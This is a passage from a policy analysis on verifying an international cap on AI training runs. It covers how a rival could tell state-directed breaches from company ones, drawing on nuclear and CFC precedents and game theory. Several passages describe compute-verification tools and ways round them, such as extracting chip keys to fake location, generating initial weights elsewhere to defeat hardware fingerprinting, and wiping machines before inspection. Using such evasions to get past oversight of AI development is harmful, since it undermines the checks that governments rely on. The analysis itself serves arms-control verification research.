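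American courts have tested some of these claims. In 2021 a judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier law. The Pentagon had based the listing largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. In 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI because the company contributed to China's defence industry, but found too little evidence that the Communist Party indirectly owned it. So even a listing that survives in court may be weak evidence of who gives the company its orders.

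Other American claims are more specific. In January 2025 the Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, saying its AI research had helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a White House memo claiming that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called this "complete nonsense". The newspaper could not verify the claim, which rested on unpublished government intelligence.

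In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and pointed to more than 150 mentions of the company in military procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Those mentions do not by themselves show willing support, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and a different private company has won some of the army's largest contracts for installing them. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military built a tool on Meta's Llama model without Meta's permission.

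### American developers, as a Chinese analyst might see them

A Chinese analyst could apply the same tests to American companies and find plenty to report. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined ceiling of $800 million exceeds the total value of the Chinese notices that McFaul and colleagues could price, but the comparison is unfair because the Pentagon may not spend the full amount and the Chinese total excludes secret contracts. Any one of the American contracts could still pay to rent the computing for the invented run.

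The analyst would also find state investors. In-Q-Tel, a fund the CIA set up in 1999, invests in technology start-ups, and in August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024, saying he would help with security. A year later the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer. If a Chinese AI company had either kind of tie to its own government, the Pentagon would probably cite it as evidence for a listing. OpenAI also installed a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and this arrangement counts as a shared laboratory.

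American officials can also compel companies to help them. The Defense Production Act lets the president order companies to put defence contracts first, and surveillance law lets the government secretly demand foreigners' messages from American providers. Anthropic disabled two models after the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which showed how quickly an official can change what a developer does.

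The United States has even signaled openly that it would not enforce one of its own laws. In January 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law banning TikTok, which Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had just upheld. The attorney general then assured companies that they would face no liability for continuing to serve the app. A Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder whether the United States would enforce an AI treaty any more reliably.

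Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any such comparison. They argue that American companies would obey an AI treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The argument has some merit, because American companies can fight their government in public. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A Chinese developer could hardly do the same. But the label may be more significant than the lawsuit, since it suggests that the American government also puts pressure on companies that refuse its demands. Dodge and Hochberg also assert, without evidence, what Beijing would do under a treaty that does not exist.

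China's power over its companies complicates the argument. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Officials and executives evidently sometimes want different things, so a Chinese company could break a limit against the government's wishes. But a government that can discipline its largest companies so severely will struggle to claim that it could not control one of them.

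### The ring magnets

In 1996, China pleaded this kind of ignorance about sales by a state-owned company. Between December 1994 and mid-1995, the company delivered about 5,000 ring magnets to A. Q. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta in Pakistan, probably for bearings in its enrichment centrifuges. The order was worth about $70,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Kahuta was closed to international inspectors, and China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

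#### What was known

American officials were confident that the sale had happened. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, an NSA intercept revealed the deal about a year after it was made. The public learned of it on 5 February 1996 from a *Washington Times* article, which the U.S. Senate's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996) reproduces.

They also knew who had sold the magnets. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* names the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation. The parent company reported directly to the State Council, the cabinet headed by Premier Li Peng. According to the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related exports, the subsidiary was set up in 1980 to market Chinese uranium, among other things. Its staff could probably guess why an enrichment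 laboratory wanted custom-made magnets.

#### What was inferred

Nobody outside China could show who had approved the sale. The CIA's director, John Deutch, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved it, and the defence secretary agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the US trade representative objected that there was no solid proof. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agencies also had an interest in promoting trade with China.

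China's account of the sale kept changing. In February its vice foreign minister did not deny the sale and called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". In later negotiations China would neither confirm nor deny it, but argued that such a deal would have been too routine to interest top officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. China also told Washington that its central authorities had not known about the sale.

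That claim was plausible. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the spokesman relayed China's explanation that central authorities might not normally regulate a $70,000 sale, and added that local organisations had a fair amount of autonomy. Ring magnets were not on the list of nuclear items that suppliers had agreed to control, and similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers. Deutch and Beijing could both have been right if a manager or a ministry official approved the sale without Li Peng's knowledge.

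#### What politics decided

American law required sanctions if China had "willfully" exported the technology. At the end of February the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had the US Export-Import Bank suspend new financing for business in China for a month while he looked for more information. Boeing and Westinghouse warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their sales. Westinghouse was negotiating with the China National Nuclear Corporation itself. In March China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. Washington also wanted Chinese support for peace talks on Korea.

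In mid-April, before any formal decision, the bank approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft to China. On 10 May the State Department announced that there would be no sanctions, because it had no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped Pakistan's weapons programme. The next day China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. Its statement did not mention ring magnets, and the agreement had no enforcement procedure.

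The American position then became firmer without any new public evidence. In May the White House said only that it had no information contradicting China's claim. By November the US under secretary of state Lynn Davis said Washington had come to believe that China's senior leaders "had no knowledge" of the sale, according to the official *Transcript* (1996) of her press conference in Beijing. Some in Congress disagreed, and a statement at a House International Relations Committee hearing claimed that Chinese officials had "orchestrated" the transfer. The public record doesn't establish either version.

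The pledge produced mixed results. According to WISE (1996), an anti-nuclear group, in October 1996 the *Washington Times* reported another secret sale of nuclear-related equipment to Pakistan, although the State Department did not conclude that China had broken its promise. The CIA later described China as the main supplier to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. But China issued regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997 and on exports with both civilian and nuclear uses in June 1998, which would make it harder to plead ignorance of any later sale.

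The "willfully" test gave China a reason to say it had not known and the United States a reason to believe it. An AI agreement that penalises a government only for what it knew would create the same incentives. A $140 million training run is harder for a government to overlook than a $70,000 sale of magnets, but other breaches would cost less than the magnets did. Renting the two H100s that could distil a model in 100 days would cost about $9,600, and a company could hand over a copy of its weights for almost nothing.

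### What an agreement could do about state-linked companies

#### Strict responsibility for large developers

An agreement could make each state responsible for every developer based there above a certain size, whatever the developer's ties to the state. The threshold might be 2,900 H100s, the same as for a training licence. If a company above it broke the cap, its home state would be in breach even if no official knew. Under this rule, proof of the magnet sale would have been enough to establish a breach in 1996, regardless of what Li Peng knew. Washington could still have found a breach and then waived the penalty for political reasons, as officials considered doing at the time.

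Like any obligation of result, strict responsibility punishes honest governments too. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a forbidden model is worth $60 billion to a cheating government and the chance of exposure is 60%. The penalty must then exceed $100 billion ($60 billion / 0.6) to make cheating unprofitable on average. At that penalty, an honest government with weak enforcement and a 30% chance of a visible breach each year would expect to pay $30 billion a year in penalties for models it never wanted. Strong enforcement would cut the chance to 5% and the expected cost to $5 billion a year.

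That $25 billion difference is the best argument for strict responsibility, since it gives every government a powerful reason to enforce the cap. But a government that did everything right would still have a one in twenty chance each year of a $100 billion bill, so many honest governments would refuse to sign. Those that did sign might protect themselves by putting officials inside their AI companies or buying the companies outright, which would make secret cheating easier. A government that wanted to cheat could also use a company just below the size limit.

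#### A list of state-linked companies

A narrower approach would hold the state strictly responsible only for companies on an agreed list, so that governments would not have to answer for companies they have little to do with. Governments would struggle to agree on the list, because the United States would name Alibaba, China would name OpenAI, and each would defend its own company. The Pentagon's experience also suggests that a list would soon be out of date. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private suppliers and research institutions they studied were not under US sanctions, and iFlytek Digital's change of owners shows how easily a company can rearrange its formal ties.

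Negotiators could write criteria for state-linked companies into the agreement instead of listing them by name. A company might count as state-linked if a government owned at least 10% of it, if it had military or intelligence contracts above $50 million a year, or if it shared machines with a military laboratory. Such a rule would treat both countries alike. It might also cover most of the leading developers in both, in which case it would differ little from holding each government strictly responsible for all its large companies.

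It would be difficult for an agreement to cover only companies that build military AI. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), so inspectors would have to look deep into both sides' secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would join partly to win government business and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The cartel might help inspectors tell what a system is for, but it would also bring developers and governments closer together, and a model trained above the cap breaks the limit whatever it is used for.

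#### Disclosure of ties

An agreement could also require large developers to declare their government shareholders, the value of their military and intelligence contracts, any officials with a role in management, and any laboratories they share with the state. For secret contracts, governments could report only the value. A false declaration would itself be a breach, and a rival could prove it without showing who ordered a training run.

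One objection to disclosing ties between firms and the state is that a cheating government would leave out the one tie that mattered. Disclosure could also make honest companies look guilty, because a developer that declared 30 ordinary government contracts would seem closer to the state than a developer that hid a single important contract. A declared tie should therefore not count as evidence of wrongdoing on its own.

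Disclosure would work better with a limited form of strict responsibility. Every large developer would declare its ties to the state, and a state that had concealed its ties to a company would automatically be responsible for that company's breaches. For other companies, penalties would depend on how well the government had enforced the cap. A government could then avoid automatic responsibility by disclosing its ties, which is much easier than guaranteeing the behaviour of every company. This still wouldn't catch a minister who privately told an executive that nobody would check, because neither of them would declare the conversation.

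## Judging whether a breach was a failure of control or deliberate cheating

A rival government will probably never learn what a minister told an executive in private, but it can find out which chips were used for the training run, who rented them and what officials did after the breach became public. It can then judge how likely it is that the state was behind the run. It should begin with questions that physical or financial evidence can answer, because if it begins by asking whether the other side cheated, its answer will mostly reflect what it already thought of them.

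In the invented case, the rival's only evidence is a former employee's story in a newspaper. The rival needs to establish whether the company broke the cap, who ran the training, who paid for it, who in the government knew, and what the government did when it learned of the run.

### Did the company break the cap?

The former employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the rival should trace the chips first. Nvidia's sales records and the host state's register, if it has one, should show where the 50,000 H200s went. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would have drawn 70 megawatts and used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in four months, which would appear on the electricity company's bills.

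Those records can show that somebody used the chips heavily, but not what for. Even if the company admits that it trained one model on all of them, it can claim that utilisation was only 19%, which would put the run just within the cap. Investigators can check that claim against the model. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 110 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^26 operations. Investigators can count the parameters if they have the weights, but they have to get the number of tokens from the company's records or staff.

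*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres use their job logs to show, before anyone accuses them, that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for an illegal run. In the invented case, the operator would have to explain about 146 million chip-hours. Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world could also show where it is, although anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

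### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, they may contain evidence of the hardware the developer used. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carried traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporters need a US licence to send those chips to China, and nobody has reported one. American officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence.

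The method, which Will DePue describes in the report, relies on the random numbers that a developer puts in a model at the start of training. A program generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of cores. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of the originals. DePue recovered that trace and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced it.

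With so many combinations, some will match by accident. DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue confirmed the matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same trace, but he ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought them very unlikely for the other five models.

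This is strong evidence about which chips created the initial weights, and fairly good evidence about which chips did the training. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that it does not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips in foreign data centres when they built these models, so the traces are consistent with either lawful rental or smuggling. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips, so these five companies either lacked the route the other four used or chose not to take it.

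For a training cap, the scale of the run matters more than the type of chip. The report estimates that the Kimi K3 run used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip and the report's assumed utilisation of 35%, 2,500 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 75 days. That is roughly an eighth of the hypothetical cap, or a quarter if Moonshot trained with 8-bit numbers throughout.

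A rival can use this method only on weights it can obtain, and a government that orders a secret model is unlikely to publish it. A developer who has read DePue's report can also generate the initial numbers on another machine. The method will therefore catch careless companies more often than governments that take precautions, and finding no trace proves very little.

### Who ran the training and who paid?

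The data centre's operator should have the contract, the customer's log-ins and the network records. The name on the contract may belong to a shell company, so investigators should also find out who logged in and who employed them. The most useful record may be the one showing where the finished weights were sent. A copy on a defence ministry server would be much stronger evidence of state involvement than a former general on the company's board. Even if the copies went only to the company's offices, the state might have ordered the training run and not yet collected the model.

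At $2 an hour, 146 million chip-hours cost about $290 million, so investigators can ask how a small subsidiary paid for them. They can start with the cloud bill, identify the bank account that paid it, and check whether the money came from sales, a loan, new shares or a government contract. A state fund could have bought shares five years earlier for many reasons, but a $290 million ministry payment made one week before the rental began needs an explanation, as does an ordinary software contract at ten times the usual price.

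The host state can hand over the cloud bill, but most of the bank accounts that paid it will be in the home state, so the rival depends on the government it suspects to trace the money further.

### What verification tools reveal about who gave the order

Most technical proposals for verifying an AI agreement would give the rival little help with these later questions. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main threat comes from "sophisticated and well-resourced nation-state actors", and that states will take part in major future AI projects. This is prudent when designing equipment, because a device that can resist an intelligence service should also resist a company. But designers who assume the state is the likely cheat don't need their tools to identify who gave the order.

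The proposed verification tools mostly provide information about chips and models. Location checks show which building a chip is in. If the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips were limited, each group could still run a model for users, but training one across groups would be very inefficient. A secure processor beside each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the job that the company declared. These tools could show that somebody broke the cap and perhaps how, but the readings would be the same whether the company acted alone or on government orders.

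The rival might learn slightly more from evidence of tampering. If somebody had extracted the secret keys from thousands of well-protected chips, an intelligence service would be an obvious suspect, though a rich company could hire people with the same skills. Of the methods Scher and Thiergart discuss, only interviews and whistleblower programmes could reveal that an official ordered the breach. They consider both likely to be effective and note that both have strong precedents.

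The most recent work on the subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

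Inquiries into intent also have to translate goals into verifiable claims. Inspectors can check whether a site hosted a run above 10^26 operations, but not whether an official wanted one. Negotiators could replace the claim about what officials wanted with several narrower ones: that no ministry paid the subsidiary, that no official had an account on the cluster, and that the inspectorate received no report about the contract before a given date. Inspectors could prove any of these false. If all of them held up, a minister could still have given the order in conversation, but only without using the state's money, machines or paperwork.

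### Who knew, and what did they do?

To find out who knew about a breach, investigators should look for documents that reached an official before it became public. In the invented case, these might include a request to send $290 million abroad, a tax return listing the foreign subsidiary, or a tip to the inspectorate. A document proves only that the information arrived. The official may have read it and done nothing, or never opened it, so investigators also need the replies, the minutes of meetings, and interviews with people who worked in the same office.

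Whistleblowers are most useful about things they saw themselves. An engineer can say how many chips the company used and which manager told her to keep them out of the logs, but she is unlikely to have seen whether a minister was involved. Her account is stronger if it includes details investigators can check, such as the date of a failed run. Investigators should also interview her colleagues separately, before they can agree on a story.

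The inquiry may never determine whether the breach was a failure of control or deliberate cheating. In the ring magnet case of 1996, American officials identified the Chinese seller and the Pakistani buyer but could not show who in China had approved the sale.

Investigators can more easily trace what the government did after it learned of the run. They can establish when officials first heard about it, when they cut off the company's access to the chips, whether they preserved the logs, and whether anybody used the model in the meantime. If officials took two days to seal the data centre, the delay might be due to ordinary confusion. But if the company deleted its logs during those two days, after a call from the ministry, the delay looks much more like deliberate cheating.

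### Putting numbers on the suspicion

Suppose the rival has confirmed the breach and begins with a 20% chance that the state directed it. The odds of state direction are therefore 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. It then discovers that a state-owned company runs the data centre. Suppose such a site is three times likelier if the state directed the run than if it did not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.75, and the probability of state direction rises to

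0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%.

The accused government now invites inspectors to the site within days. If an honest government is four times as likely to do that as a cheating one, the odds of cheating fall from 0.75 to 0.75 / 4, or about 0.19, which is a probability of about 16%. The rival is less suspicious than it was before it learned who ran the site.

That conclusion is too generous, because the ratio of four assumes that cheating governments don't react to the test. Once they know that quick access lowers suspicion, they can copy the run's results, wipe the machines and invite the inspectors in. If honest governments offer access 80% of the time and cheating governments offer it 20% of the time, the ratio is four. If cheating governments start offering it 70% of the time, the ratio falls to 8/7, and an invitation reduces the probability of cheating only from 43% to 40%.

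The rival should therefore give weight only to acts that would be much more damaging to a cheating government than to an honest one. It could ask for the subsidiary's complete bank records, or for private interviews with the engineers in a neutral country, with their families allowed to travel. An honest government might dislike these requests, but a cheating one would risk exposure by agreeing to them. The table uses assumed rates of agreement of 60% for honest governments and 5% for cheating ones. Each of the last three rows starts from the 43% in the second row.

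| What the rival learns | Effect on the odds of state direction | Probability of state direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the breach | None | 20% |
| A state-owned company runs the site | Multiplied by 3 | 43% |
| Prompt access, if cheats rarely offer it | Divided by 4 | 16% |
| Prompt access, if cheats have learned to offer it | Divided by about 1.1 | 40% |
| Access that would expose a cheat | Divided by 12 | 6% |

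Analysts can also make the opposite mistake by counting the same evidence several times. A state-owned site, a state shareholder and an official on the board might each seem three times as likely if the state directed the breach than if it did not. Tripling the odds for each would raise the probability of state direction from 20% to 87%. But if one state company bought a stake, put its own manager on the board and rented out its data centre, all three facts may come from one ordinary business deal.

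### South Korea's uranium experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, that its scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they used lasers to separate 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal. The enrichment averaged 10.2% and peaked at 77%. The 200 milligrams contained less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the agency uses as its yardstick for one bomb.

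The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004. It said that the institute's president alone had authorised them and that 14 scientists had taken part as a sideline to a project on other elements. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the institute did not tell the science ministry about the work until late that month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*, South Korea's ambassador to the agency blamed "very ambitious" scientists.

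#### Reasons to doubt the government

South Korea had behaved as if it had something to hide. It refused the agency's requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples. It kept insisting that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material, although the institute had carried out at least ten related experiments with uranium between 1993 and 2000.

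South Korea had also kept earlier plutonium work secret. In November 1997 the agency found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a shielded chamber at a research reactor in Seoul. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 the government admitted that scientists had separated plutonium in 1982. South Korea's records from May 1982 had listed the fuel as being in the reactor core when the scientists had already removed and dissolved it.

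According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, an unnamed diplomat close to the agency thought more senior officials had probably known about the enrichment, given the number of government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive inspectors.

#### What the inspectors could check

Inspectors made three trips between late August and early November 2004. They interviewed scientists, examined records, took samples and put seals on the dismantled lasers. Computer models of the equipment matched the enrichment levels that South Korea had declared, and the first samples of the product showed enrichment of about 10%. The inspectors also found some work on producing uranium metal that South Korea had left out of its August declaration.

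The inspectors could not reconstruct everything. South Korea said it had made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, and inspectors verified the 133 kilograms that remained. But workers had dismantled the laboratories in 1994, so the agency could not confirm the original amount. Officials said no operating records from the plutonium experiment survived. From the physical evidence, inspectors could establish what the scientists had done in 2000 and on roughly what scale, but not who in Seoul had known.

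#### How the case ended

On 26 November 2004 the agency's governing board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern". The board also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating (chair's conclusion, IAEA 2004). It did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who had headed the agency's inspections, thought the board had set a bad precedent. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he argues that South Korea plainly failed to comply, because its undeclared work went on for a long time and some of its early conduct looked like concealment. He also thinks politics dominated the decision. The board had not yet formally found Iran in non-compliance for much more serious violations, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's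 nuclear programme. But he saw no sign of military involvement and no grounds for concluding that South Korea had a policy of concealment.

The agency ended its investigation in June 2008, when it reported "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*. Nearly four years of wider access settled the matter. South Korea had accepted that access under an additional protocol, which came into force in February 2004 and gave inspectors more information and more places to visit. In the terms of the probability example, accepting it would have been fairly risky for a government with a hidden weapons programme, because inspectors might have found the programme. South Korea's earlier denials had carried no such risk, and they turned out to be false.

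The board never established who had known. It could accept that uncertainty partly because 200 milligrams of uranium was too little to threaten anyone. Breaches of an AI agreement would seldom be so harmless, since a company that exceeds a training cap may end up with a complete and useful model.

### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

The second case began with measurements from outside the country. Manufacturers used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010, with very limited exceptions. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual global emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012.

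#### From the air to two provinces

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) worked out where much of the extra gas came from. They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jump when the wind brings polluted air from a source. The scientists used weather records and computer models to trace the air's path, then estimated how much gas each region must have released to produce the readings.

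Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Hebei and Shandong. The Environmental Investigation Agency, the campaign group that published *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, had already investigated on the ground in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of the gas among Chinese foam makers. The two kinds of evidence supported each other. The air measurements showed how much was being emitted and from which region, but not who was responsible. The investigators found users of the gas but could not measure the total.

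#### Emissions fall again

Chinese authorities closed some illegal production sites. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes a government crackdown after the studies and investigations. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to their 2008–2012 average. Science News reports that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall.

Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that someone in the region had produced CFC-11 after the ban and that production fell during 2017 and 2018. By 2019 the region held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 than before 2013, probably in new foam. They thought the world had still avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, "perhaps owing to timely reporting and subsequent action" by Chinese industry and government.

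Foreign stations recorded the fall in emissions, so nobody had to rely on China's own account. The fall was good evidence that the Chinese government could stop most of the production once it tried, but much weaker evidence about what officials had known earlier. International scrutiny could have led the government to close the factories whether it had tolerated them or had only just discovered them. The atmospheric studies were not meant to settle which was true, and other countries had less need to know once emissions were falling.

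Rivals could not watch an AI company this way, because a training run releases no distinctive gas for foreign stations to measure.

### When proof of innocence exposes secrets

South Korea could let inspectors into its laser laboratory without revealing much about its armed forces. A government accused over an AI model may find this harder, because to prove that its army did not run the training, it might have to show what the army's chips were doing instead. Job logs can reveal a company's training methods, and a map of data centres would help anyone who planned to sabotage them.

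In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must make a state's weapons transparent enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Where no inspection can meet this standard, rivals keep arming even though both would gain from a deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements, also discusses how to manage trade-offs between transparency and security.

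One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Some of the sites they wanted to see also housed the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and he feared that inspections would expose them. His fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The United States treated the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

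In the probability example, if honest governments accept a demanding inspection 60% of the time and cheating ones 5%, a refusal raises the probability of state direction from 43% to 64%. But if the inspection would expose so many military secrets that only 10% of honest governments would accept it, a refusal raises the probability to just 44%. The rival then learns almost nothing from the refusal, even though it asked for the most intrusive inspection available.

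Narrower requests are therefore often more informative. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection if it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. An inspector checking AI limits could similarly ask for the total chip-hours used at a military site without asking what the chips computed, or for one subsidiary's bank records instead of the whole company's. Scher and Thiergart describe protected computing environments that would run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's data from the other, but they warn that current chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state.

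### What a rival can tell apart

A rival can often establish that a company broke the cap, especially if the host government cooperates. It can sometimes also prove that the government directed the breach, for example by finding a payment, a log-in or a copy of the weights on a government server. It can't fully prove that the government gave no order, but it can show that an order was unlikely if it had enough access to detect cheating and found no sign of it.

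Toleration is harder to identify than state direction, which the probability example did not show. In that example, the chance of state direction fell to 6% after the government granted the access that a directing government would most want to refuse. The other 94% included governments that had looked away as well as governments that had honestly tried to prevent the breach. If the two were equally likely beforehand, each now has a 47% chance. Opening the subsidiary's bank records does not separate them, because a government that merely looked away made no payments. It has nothing in the accounts to hide, so it can agree to requests that a directing government would have to refuse.

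To detect toleration, investigators need the inspectorate's files, including tips nobody followed up, cases a superior closed and staffing requests the ministry turned down. Suppose 60% of honest governments would open these files, but only 20% of governments that tolerated the breach would. If the accused government opens them and investigators find nothing incriminating, the chance of toleration falls from 47% to about 24%. It can't fall much further, because an official who decided never to ask about rented chips may have written nothing down.

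## Responding to a breach without ending the agreement

Even after a good investigation, a rival may think there is a one in four chance that the other government tolerated the breach, and it has to respond anyway. If it treats every breach as cheating and pulls out, the agreement will end the first time a company slips past an honest government. But forgiving every breach that the other side calls an accident would let a dishonest government keep cheating by calling its breaches accidents.

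Arms control has long had this difficulty. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists "problems of control" among the sources of uncertainty between rivals, along with deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence and problems of interpretation.

### Retaliation when some breaches are accidents

Game theorists study the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the game goes on long enough, fear of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. For an AI limit, a round might be a year, and a state defects if a company under its authority breaks the limit.

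The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. It works well when every defection is deliberate, but badly when some are accidents. Suppose an American company breaks the cap against its government's wishes in the first year. China retaliates in the second year by letting a Chinese company do the same, while the United States complies. In the third year the United States retaliates and China complies. They could alternate like this indefinitely, although neither government wanted to cheat.

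A harsher strategy, called "grim", is to stop cooperating for good after a single defection. The 1996 article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom shows why a demanding agreement may seem to need a threat nearly this severe. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. If the cut is only 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods deters cheating. A cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent suspension, and no threat of suspension can sustain a deeper cut. By this reasoning, a tight AI cap needs severe penalties. But the example leaves out accidental defections, and a severe penalty does the most harm when it falls on an honest state.

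Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that when monitoring is poor, a state may retaliate against a violation that never happened and set off a spiral of counter-retaliation. The parties could reduce the penalty, but Downs, drawing on two books he wrote with David Rocke, thinks it is more efficient to increase it and require more evidence before anyone applies it. The poorer the information, the more evidence they should require. He adds that this is awkward for politicians, because a leader who waits for more evidence appears to be ignoring cheating. A threshold written into the agreement would at least help that leader justify waiting.

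Unlike Downs's false alarms, a company's breach of the cap is a real violation, and the doubt is about the government's part in it. A high threshold therefore makes sense for punishing the government but not for stopping the run, which is dangerous whoever ordered it.

Experiments also support some patience. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the repeated game for small sums of money. In most sessions, the computer reversed one in eight of the players' choices, and players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where cooperation could be profitable, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. The successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing a later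 one. But when cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost the cooperator, players who always defected earned the most.

The players could be patient because one defection cost them a few cents. But one forbidden model might give a state a lasting advantage, so a rival can't simply wait for a second violation before responding.

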